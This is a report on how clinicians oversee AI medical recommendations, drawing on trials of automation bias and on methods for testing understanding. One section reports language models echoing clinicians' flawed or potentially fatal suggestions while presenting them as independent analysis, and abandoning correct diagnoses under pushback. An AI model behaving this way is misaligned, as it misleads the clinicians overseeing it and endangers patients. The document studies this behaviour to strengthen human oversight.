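An explanation is meant to give clinicians reasons that they can check against what they know about the patient. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format matters. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a language model, in one of these formats:

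- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- a chain of thought that reasoned step by step towards one diagnosis

The table shows how accurate GPT-4 was in each format and how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
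|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the one with the single diagnosis does not, because radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning.

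The chain-of-thought group also received better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The chain of thought kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but not when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or wrong across all formats. That restriction, though, removed many of the cases where AI support made the most difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the list than for the chain of thought.

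The list may have done badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues point to research in which people judging diagrams of possible causes overlooked causes that were missing. Similarly, if a tool offered Dr Parker five ways to give her patient an anticoagulant, she might be less likely to think of monitoring the patient without drugs.

### How a fluent explanation raises acceptance

Language models write clearly and confidently even when they are wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, because it can convey more confidence than the output deserves. However, Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

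Readers can also mistake following an argument for checking it. A rationale for the wrong apixaban dose could be correct at every step and still leave out the new creatinine result. A clinician who followed that rationale and agreed with it would not understand the patient any better.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation without helping them judge it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments outside medicine in which people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding an explanation increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. People also took longer to decide when the explanation was persuasive, so a hospital shouldn't treat time spent on the approval screen as proof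 of scrutiny.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall performance improved, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

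Earlier medical trials also give reasons for caution about explanations. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, psychiatrists and other clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with a list of the patient's features. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Expertise may offer some protection. In experiments on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues, cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

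Some evidence also favours explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. They also agreed with more of its correct answers.

Checking may be easier on such a test because everything needed to judge the argument is on the page. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests judging explanations in hospitals by whether they make a recommendation easier to check. A line with the creatinine value and its date helps a clinician check the apixaban dose, while three paragraphs on stroke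 prevention slow the check down.

### Citations

Citations are meant to let clinicians check advice against a guideline or study instead of trusting the model's wording. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis or treatment. They answered alone first, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer.

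The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct answers with wrong ones. Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations:

| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

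The physicians had some reason to give weight to the citations. On questions that three of them had rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most raters thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to support its answer, physicians whose own answer had been right usually gave it up.

These last figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. A physician who already found the AI convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the citation may not have caused the change of mind.

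Checking a citation can also miss errors specific to the patient. A clinician who finds the standard dose on the apixaban label has confirmed only the general claim. To check whether that dose suits this patient, the clinician would also have to read the criteria for a lower dose and compare them with the patient's current results.

### Thinking first

In a think-first procedure, clinicians work through the patient's details before they see the AI's recommendation, so that they have something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs of this general kind, known as cognitive forcing, on 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance on AI compared with simple explanations. They helped people who enjoy demanding thinking the most, which suggests that a think-first procedure may be less useful to the clinicians who most need it.

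Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, and three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial also committed to an answer first, but when the AI contradicted 48 of their correct answers with wrong ones, they gave up 17.

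### When the AI gets worse during use

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking first helps when a reliable tool starts to fail. Their 48 participants in Germany were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal.

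The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They edited its advice so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed.

Half the participants saw the AI's classification before hearing each recording. The think-first group listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's classification and could listen again and revise their answer. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every fifth recording.

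Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI's classifications were all wrong. There were only two possible answers, so each mistake in the last block meant accepting the AI's classification. Participants accepted about 42% of these wrong classifications.

Thinking first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the think-first group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each group had only 24 people, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

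The think-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants became less confident in them. From the second block onwards, they were less accurate with the AI than without it, so they were giving up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than the system because they had heard it was 96% accurate. Repeated disagreement would be a sensible reason for self-doubt if the AI were still that accurate, but here the disagreement was a sign that the AI had failed.

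Few participants recognised this sign. Without prompting, 12.5%, three people in each group, mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People working with an AI should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than they would without it. In the first block, participants were 81% accurate and the AI was 90% accurate, so their involvement lowered accuracy. In the later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working alone. The first standard therefore matters more when a hospital has an excellent tool, because review may add nothing, and the second matters more when the tool may fail, because clinicians might do better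 without it.

The experiment exaggerated some features of a real malfunction. The AI deteriorated within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and ended up wrong every time. Real failures may be subtler or come and go. The mismatched displays appeared only in the last block, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the displays from that of the AI's errors. Many participants were inexperienced, although experience did not affect the results.

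Participants also had little chance to show thick understanding. They knew the patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the recording was made, but had no medical history, vital signs or patient to examine. Thinking first may work better when a clinician can return to the record and find a definite reason to disagree, such as a new creatinine result. Still, the experiment shows that recording an answer first is not enough to make clinicians stand by it. It also gives hospitals another reason to monitor a tool's error rate themselves.

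### When clinicians should share their view with the AI

Language models add a complication because clinicians can share their own views before asking for advice. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes the advice. They gave 61 published hospital cases to eight language models in 21 configurations, some allowing more reasoning than others. Each model analysed a case first without clinician input, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then with flawed input that left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps an inexperienced doctor might take.

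Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain probably came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the right answer. Flawed input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the worst-affected model. The input had these effects even though the models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

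The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had rated each flawed step by how badly it could hurt the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps rated as potentially fatal at least once in 20 runs, while the best configuration of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. Several newer models that spent longer reasoning were harder to mislead, so a hospital needs to test the particular model and settings it uses.

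The danger in sign-off is that the AI's agreement looks like independent confirmation. Suppose a clinician tells the AI that a patient with breathlessness probably has pneumonia, and the AI returns a plan that starts with antibiotics. The clinician may conclude that two separate assessments agree, when the AI has partly repeated the clinician's own. Lopez and colleagues note that this is harder to detect than open flattery, because the AI presents the borrowed content as its own analysis.

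Whether a model changes its diagnosis when a clinician argues with it may also reveal little about who is right. GPT-4o always dropped a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the correct one, but it also dropped a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The GPT-5 versions that reasoned before answering seldom changed their diagnoses in either case.

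Lopez and colleagues recommend that users ask easily swayed models for an independent assessment before sharing their own view. A clinician can do this and still think first by writing down a judgment where the AI cannot read it, asking for the AI's recommendation, and then comparing the two.

If the clinician has to share a view with the model, it helps to say that they are unsure. In tests on three models, adding that the clinician was not confident recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to flawed input, and kept the benefit of expert input. It also reduced repetition of mildly and moderately harmful steps, but did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous ones.

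Another safeguard is to run the same case several times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half the answers. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the helpful ones. Losing the other helpful steps could also matter, if one of them was the test the patient needed.

These simulations show how the models' advice changed, but not what clinicians would have done with it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about that from 70 American physicians. It compared physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first with physicians who worked through the case and then gave GPT-4 both the case and their answers.

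Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than physicians without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second.

The trial doesn't settle whether clinicians should think first, because it didn't separate the effect of thinking first from the effect of telling the AI their answers. When physicians shared their answers, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's advice also contained no planted errors, so the trial could not show whether seeing the AI's view first makes physicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

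### Training in how AI works

Training is meant to make clinicians more critical by teaching them what AI tools do well and how they fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

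Physicians who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14.0 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups scored equally well on the three cases with correct recommendations, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

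Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians trained to use language models scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

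Every physician in both trials had received the training, so neither trial shows how much it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points to the planted errors, or about the same number.

Courses like this mainly teach thin understanding. Practice on cases with hidden patient-specific errors might better help clinicians notice which fact about the patient makes a recommendation wrong, but neither trial tested this.

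### A traffic light beside the recommendation

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested prompting physicians as they made decisions. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a two-part nudge, a small change to the display meant to influence how they read the advice.

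One part was ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above this but below 100%, and green meant all three models gave a rating of 100%.

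Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest benefit from any of the aids in trials with planted errors, but the interval includes very small effects. Because the physicians saw both parts together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The average score also doesn't show whether the warnings made physicians reject more correct advice.

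An accuracy figure may not always encourage caution. Schlicker and colleagues suspected that their 96% figure made participants trust a failing system too much. The figure in the nudge, by contrast, was a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and a red or orange light could draw attention to a particular recommendation. A hospital that displays only average accuracy may make clinicians less cautious.

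The traffic light shows clinicians where to look more carefully, but doesn't identify the problem. It also works only if the models detect the problem. The planted errors were flaws in clinical reasoning that another model could find by reading the case. But if three models all used the same outdated creatinine result, a green light could appear beside the wrong apixaban dose and give the clinician another reason to accept it.

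### What a hospital can reasonably adopt

Most of this evidence concerns diagnosis, though Chanda and colleagues included treatment questions. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Neither study tested whether an aid helps clinicians find a relevant fact that the AI has missed. In most of the diagnostic trials, the researchers supplied all the information in advance. A clinician approving a treatment may need to look for a newer result or ask what the patient wants, so the effects could be quite different from those in the diagnostic trials.

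The safest first step is a display that makes the recommendation easy to check. For apixaban, it could list the label's three criteria, the value used for each and its date, any newer result in the record, and the change that would lower the dose. A clinician could compare these with the patient in a few seconds. No trial has tested this exact display, but it is based on evidence that explanations help when they reduce the work of checking. The hospital could put any longer rationale behind a link, and link citations directly to the passage describing which patients the advice covers.

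For serious decisions that are not urgent, a hospital could also ask clinicians to record a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. This takes time, and the trials don't justify requiring it for every order, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may help preserve clinicians' skills. Participants in their experiment recorded only an answer and a confidence rating. A hospital could ask clinicians for a treatment and the fact about the patient that matters most to the choice, so they have a specific reason to revisit if the AI disagrees. The software should not pass this note to the AI until the AI has made its recommendation.

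Training is worth providing because clinicians need to know what a tool can and cannot do, but a hospital should not treat a course certificate as evidence that someone can judge the tool's recommendations. Traffic-light signals beside recommendations are promising enough to pilot. During the pilot, the hospital should count how often clinicians reject correct recommendations as well as how often they accept wrong ones. It should also check how often a green light appears beside a recommendation based on old or missing data.

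## Testing understanding with questions

The most direct way to find out what a clinician understood about a recommendation is to ask them soon after they approve it. Few experiments with AI advice have done this, so a hospital would have to write its own test. It can borrow from the interviews doctors use to judge whether patients can make treatment decisions, and from those in which medical regulators question doctors about their own cases.

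### The four abilities in a capacity assessment

A patient's consent is valid only if the patient has the capacity to decide, and doctors assess that capacity when they have reason to doubt it. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso's *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988) describes four skills used in legal standards for capacity. Appelbaum's *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007) matches each skill with questions a doctor can ask. The table paraphrases some of these questions and shows what each skill would mean for a clinician who approves an AI recommendation.

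| Ability | A question for the patient | Equivalent in the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What did your doctor tell you about the treatment and its risks? | Thin: can say what the tool recommends and what the treatment does |
| Appreciation | What is the treatment likely to do for you? | Thick: can say how it applies to this patient |
| Reasoning | What makes this option better than the other one? | Thick: can compare options and reason from the facts |
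| Expressing a choice | What have you decided? | The signature |

Appelbaum's example is a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer who refuses an amputation. Such a patient might show understanding by repeating that untreated gangrene can kill, but lack appreciation because she doesn't believe it could kill her. A clinician who knows a drug's usual dose but not whether it suits the patient has a similar gap.

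Assessors often use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview that they adapt to the patient's decision. *Assessment of decisional capacity* (Kupsch, Gather and colleagues, 2025) reviewed it along with 22 other instruments. These instruments test appreciation in two main ways. Some test whether patients accept that they are ill and that treatment might help, and others test whether patients can foresee the possible consequences of their decision. The second approach is better for testing clinicians, who seldom deny that the patient is ill.

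The interview would need other changes too. Before assessing a patient, the examiner makes sure that someone has explained the relevant facts. Doing the same for a clinician would give away the answer, since the test is partly about whether the clinician noticed those facts. The standard would also differ. Appelbaum thinks doctors should find only the patients at the very bottom of the range of ability incapable, because a democracy presumes that the vast majority of people can make their own decisions. A hospital can expect much more of someone who decides on a patient's behalf. As with patients, it could demand more ability when the consequences are more serious.

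All 23 instruments assess patients. Adapting the capacity interview to clinicians who approve AI recommendations is a proposal, and no published study appears to have validated it.

### Why "Do you understand?" is a poor question

Organisations often check understanding by asking people whether they understand, or by having them sign a form that says so. Bair (2026) argues in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* that this is the wrong kind of evidence. In Bair's account, consent procedures treat understanding as a private mental state that people acquire by receiving information. Bair follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating it as an ability that people demonstrate by using it. A patient who ticks "I understand the risks" has therefore not shown that they understand them, and a clinician who ticks "I have reviewed this recommendation" has not shown that they understand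 the recommendation.

Such answers can also be misleading in practice. *Assessing patients' understanding* (Coleman, 2026) lists nods, murmurs of "OK" and replies to "Does that make sense?" as misleading feedback. *Patient understanding of oral information* (2022) compared patients' ratings of their own understanding with professionals' ratings. Agreement, measured by the kappa statistic, ranged from 0.05 to 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the ratings differed, the patients' were usually higher.

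Bair recommends teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what a professional has told them. Methods like this have improved comprehension more consistently than efforts to make consent forms easier to read. With clinicians, though, teach-back alone would mostly test thin understanding. A clinician could explain the recommended apixaban dose perfectly and still not know that the patient's kidney function had changed.

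Philosophers who write about understanding suggest further questions to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Alison Hills points out that a person can accept on someone's word that "this is so because of that" with only a dim sense of how the two are related. To understand the claim, they must also be able to draw inferences from the relationship. Stephen Grimm similarly holds that someone who grasps how things depend on one another can anticipate whether and how changing one will change the others.

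A clinician might read that the AI recommended 5 mg of apixaban because the patient met only one of the label's three criteria for a lower dose. Anyone could repeat that explanation without understanding it. A clinician who understands it can also say that, if nothing else changed, a fall in weight from 71 kg to 58 kg would halve the dose, while turning 83 would make no difference.

Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa deny that this ability is special, arguing that understanding needs no abilities beyond those involved in ordinary knowledge. A hospital can use what-if questions without settling this, as long as people who understand can usually answer them. Rancourt (2016), in *Understanding and Its Role in Inquiry*, even defines understanding a subject as being able to find and use the relevant information to answer questions about it. On Strevens's (2024) rival account, grasping a property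 means being able to recognise instances of it. That would favour a different test, such as showing clinicians several patients and asking which ones the recommendation suits.

### How regulators question doctors about their own cases

Doctors already answer questions of this kind in chart-stimulated recall, an oral examination based on the record of a patient they have treated. *A Case for Caution* (Reddy, Endo and colleagues, 2015) reports that assessors use it with practising physicians in Canada and the United Kingdom, and mainly with trainees in the United States.

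*Chart Review & Chart Stimulated Recall* (2021), from CPSA, the medical regulator in Alberta, Canada, includes an interview guide. One of its questions is "What specific features led you to the management you chose?" Others cover which treatments the doctor ruled out, whether anything special about the patient influenced the decision, and what the doctor wishes they had known. These questions come close to testing thick understanding. None of them is about what new fact would change the decision, but script concordance tests cover something similar. According to *Clinical Reasoning*, these tests assess how new information affects a diagnosis or the likelihood of taking a particular action.

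*A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* (Sinnott, Kelly and Bradley, 2017) describes chart-stimulated recall as a reliable and valid way to assess doctors' competence. However, Reddy and colleagues think it should not be the only basis for a high-stakes decision about a trainee, because assessors usually cover few cases and question people in different ways. This evidence is closer to what a hospital needs than the evidence on capacity interviews, because it concerns clinicians. But it comes from decisions the doctors made themselves rather than recommendations they approved.

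### Running the test

The hospital, not the clinician, should choose the cases. Random selection gives the best picture of ordinary approvals. A hospital looking for weaknesses could instead pick recommendations that depend heavily on the individual patient, such as doses that vary with kidney function. Alberta's regulator, CPSA, similarly asks assessors to discuss 10 of the 30 charts they have reviewed, preferably ones that concerned them (*Summative Assessment Chart Stimulated Recall Package*, 2021). The hospital should report random and selected cases separately, because the selected ones will probably produce lower scores.

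There is little evidence on how many cases each clinician needs. Two of the studies that Sinnott and colleagues reviewed treated three to five as enough, relying on earlier work on assessing competence. The others gave no empirical basis for their numbers.

The interviewer reads the record first, then questions the clinician within a few minutes of the approval and before the clinician reopens the chart. In chart-stimulated recall, by contrast, doctors use the chart to jog their memory. Here the chart stays closed because a clinician looking at it could find good reasons for an approval they had given without any. This makes the test partly a test of memory, so raters should accept "about 1.7, and rising" as readily as the exact figure. The interviewer can then let the clinician open the chart and answer again, and record the second answers separately. A clinician who does much better the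 second time can reason about the case but probably didn't look closely enough before signing.

These interviews concern real patients. If the interviewer sees a dangerous order in the record, they should stop it at once, even if that spoils the test.

The interviewer asks five questions:

1. What does the system recommend?
2. Which of this patient's facts does the recommendation rest on?
3. What new fact would change it?
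4. What is the best alternative, and why not that?
5. What would show tomorrow that it was wrong?

The first question tests thin understanding, and the other four test thick understanding. The second asks how the recommendation applies to the patient, the third and fourth ask the clinician to reason from it, and the fifth asks what to expect if the recommendation is wrong. The questions also work when the clinician has changed or rejected the recommendation.

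### Scoring the answers

According to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, the MacArthur interview gives 2 points for an adequate answer, 1 for a partly sufficient one and 0 for an insufficient one. A hospital could use the same scale. For the last four questions, an answer would earn 2 if it was correct and specific to the patient, 1 if it was correct but would fit almost anyone taking the drug, and 0 if it was wrong or missing. Someone who knows the treatment well should write model answers for each case before the interview.

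Two raters should score every interview without seeing each other's scores. In Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists each interviewed 13 patients and scored recordings of the other 26. Their scores had correlations from 0.96 to 1 across the four abilities. In the original study, *The MacCAT-T* (1997), the figures were 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation, according to the University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*. Raters in that study agreed slightly less about reasoning and appreciation, the two abilities that correspond to thick understanding.

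A new test without careful scoring rules would probably do worse. Appelbaum describes a study in which five physicians watched videotaped capacity assessments and agreed no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14. Giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

The hospital should report kappa as well as the percentage of matching scores, because raters who give mostly 2s will often match by luck. Suppose two raters score 50 answers from ten interviews and match on 40, or 80%. Each gave thirty 2s, ten 1s and ten 0s. By chance they would match on 60% × 60% + 20% × 20% + 20% × 20% = 44% of answers, or 22. They matched on 18 more than that, out of a possible 28 more, so kappa is 18/28, or 0.64.

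Agreement between raters doesn't show that the scores measure understanding, since two raters can share a mistaken idea of a good answer. Capacity instruments have this weakness too. Kupsch and colleagues note that there is no accepted gold standard for validating them, so researchers often compare them with expert judgment or other instruments. A hospital could do better by checking whether clinicians with high scores also catch more patient-specific errors.

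### Two sets of answers about apixaban

In the apixaban case, the AI recommended 5 mg twice daily for an 82-year-old because it used an old creatinine result of 1.1 instead of today's 1.7. Suppose one clinician approved this dose and another changed it to 2.5 mg before signing.

| Question | Clinician who approved 5 mg | Score | Clinician who changed it to 2.5 mg | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it recommend? | "Apixaban, 5 mg twice a day, to prevent a stroke." | 2 | "5 mg twice a day." | 2 |
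| Which facts does it rest on? | "The atrial fibrillation, and being elderly." | 1 | "Age, a weight of 71 kg and a creatinine of 1.1, but that was six months ago. It's 1.7 now." | 2 |
| What would change it? | "Nothing I can think of. It's the standard dose." | 0 | "The new creatinine does. If it settled below 1.5, I'd go back to 5." | 2 |
| Best alternative, and why not? | "Warfarin, but that needs regular blood tests." | 1 | "2.5 mg. I ordered it, because the patient meets two of the three criteria." | 2 |
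| What would show it was wrong? | "Bleeding." | 1 | "For my dose, a repeat creatinine back at 1.1." | 1 or 2 |

The first clinician's answers are mostly true. Warfarin needs regular blood tests, and bleeding would be a reason to reconsider. But the answers would fit almost any older patient on apixaban, and none mentions the kidneys. The two raters might reasonably disagree about the second clinician's last answer. It names a specific test, but one normal result might not show that the kidneys had recovered.

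A hospital should report the score for each question separately. The MacArthur interview likewise has no total score or cut-off. Adding up the scores would give the first clinician 5 out of 10, which sounds as if they half understood the case. A clinician who scores 2 on the first question and low on the rest has a limited understanding, whatever the total.

The hospital could have distinguished these two clinicians by their orders alone. The questions are more useful when the recommendation is right. If today's creatinine had still been 1.1, both clinicians would have correctly approved 5 mg. The first clinician could still have given the same answers as in the actual case, which would have revealed a weakness before it led to a wrong dose.

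### How the test can mislead

Clinicians will soon learn the five questions, and some will prepare answers that suit many drugs, such as "kidney function, weight and interactions". Rehearsed answers repeat the same phrases for different patients and tend to fail when the interviewer changes a number, for example by asking, "Suppose the weight were 58 kg?" Raters should also have a copy of the rationale the AI displayed, so that they don't give full marks for reciting it. The MacArthur interview has a similar safeguard. According to *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms Impact Clinical Competence in Alzheimer's Disease*, its reasoning questions are meant to elicit consequences that the interviewer has not already mentioned. Some rehearsal may be harmless, or even useful if it gets clinicians into the habit of checking the date of a creatinine result.

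Clinicians asked why they approved a recommendation may make up their reasons afterwards, sometimes without realising it. Ankolekar (2026) warns that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may give an explanation that reflects its conclusion instead of an independent assessment. The hospital can compare the answers with the record system's access log. If a clinician says they checked today's creatinine but never opened the laboratory results, they may have invented the reason, though a nurse could have told them the result.

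A clinician who can give a correct, specific justification on the spot has the ability that Bair equates with understanding. But they may not have used it when they approved the recommendation, and the patient's safety depends on them using it. Good answers alone therefore cannot establish that the approval was careful.

People also overrate how well they can explain things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that people often think they understand how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't. A hospital can check for this by asking its clinicians to rate their understanding from 0 to 10 before the first question. A high rating followed by a low score suggests that the clinician would not have known to ask for help. The ratings should not count towards the score.

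Assessors can also wrongly conclude that a clinician doesn't understand. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand a thing without being able to explain it, and an experienced clinician may handle a case well but describe it badly. Reddy and colleagues warn that assessors can mistake hesitation in a second language for weak reasoning, and that a cardiologist and a lung specialist may steer the same case towards different diagnoses. Appelbaum says doctors should, if possible, assess a patient twice, at different times, before finding them incapable. A clinician who does badly in one interview should likewise get at least a second one at a different time.

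Clinicians who expect questions may read the record more carefully than usual, so a short, announced round of testing will make the hospital look better than it is. The access log can also show this change, if clinicians open more results or take longer over approvals during the weeks of interviews. Occasional interviews at random throughout the year should give more accurate results, and it would be a further benefit if they made clinicians a little more careful all year.

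The interviews also take time. *Using Chart Review and Chart-Stimulated Recall for Resident Assessment* (2018) suggests 15 to 20 minutes per session, and Alberta's regulator allows about two hours for ten charts. Reddy and colleagues calculate that examining 64 trainees three times a year, for 20 minutes each time, would take about 64 hours of staff time, excluding preparation and feedback. Five questions about one recommendation might take only five minutes, although nobody has tested this. At that length, interviewing 60 clinicians about three cases each would take 15 hours, or 45 hours of staff time counting the clinician, the interviewer and a second rater who listens to the recording.

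If the test takes too long, the first sign will probably be that some interviews don't take place. Among the studies Sinnott and colleagues reviewed that reported a figure, between 6% and 50% of invited doctors agreed to take part. The busiest clinicians may be the most likely to decline, and they may also approve recommendations fastest. A hospital should therefore publish how many interviews it planned and how many it completed, and find out which wards the missing ones came from.

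## Testing understanding with planted errors

Interviews can show that clinicians are able to reason about a patient, but not that they did so before approving a recommendation. To find out what clinicians actually do, a hospital can plant errors by putting wrong recommendations in a test and seeing whether clinicians catch them. Planting errors takes more work than reading the approval log, but the log doesn't record which recommendations were wrong.

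### Why approval logs are not enough

The tool that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. The table compares four clinicians who each review all 1,000.

| Clinician | Errors corrected | Correct advice overridden | Total overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Catches 60% of errors, overrides 2% of correct advice | 30 | 19 | 49 | 961 |
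| Catches 60% of errors, overrides 4% of correct advice | 30 | 38 | 68 | 942 |
| Overrides 49 recommendations at random | 2 or 3 | 46 or 47 | 49 | About 906 |

The log records only the total number of overrides, so it can't distinguish the careful clinician who is right 961 times from the one who overrides at random, because both made 49 overrides. Approving everything can also do better than a review that rejects too much correct advice.

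A hospital can learn more by having an expert review the overrides. There are only 49 or 68 of them, and the review would show how many rejected correct advice. Missed errors are much harder to find. The careful clinician's 951 approvals include 20 errors, so a reviewer would have to read about 48 charts to find each one, and might miss some too. If the hospital plants the errors, it already knows which charts contain them.

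Logs are also hard to interpret when clinicians don't respond to a warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that showed red alerts to clinicians at Penda's clinics. Early in the study, 35% to 40% of the alerts stayed unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group without AI. The rate alone could not show whether clinicians had missed the alerts or had seen them and decided not to act.

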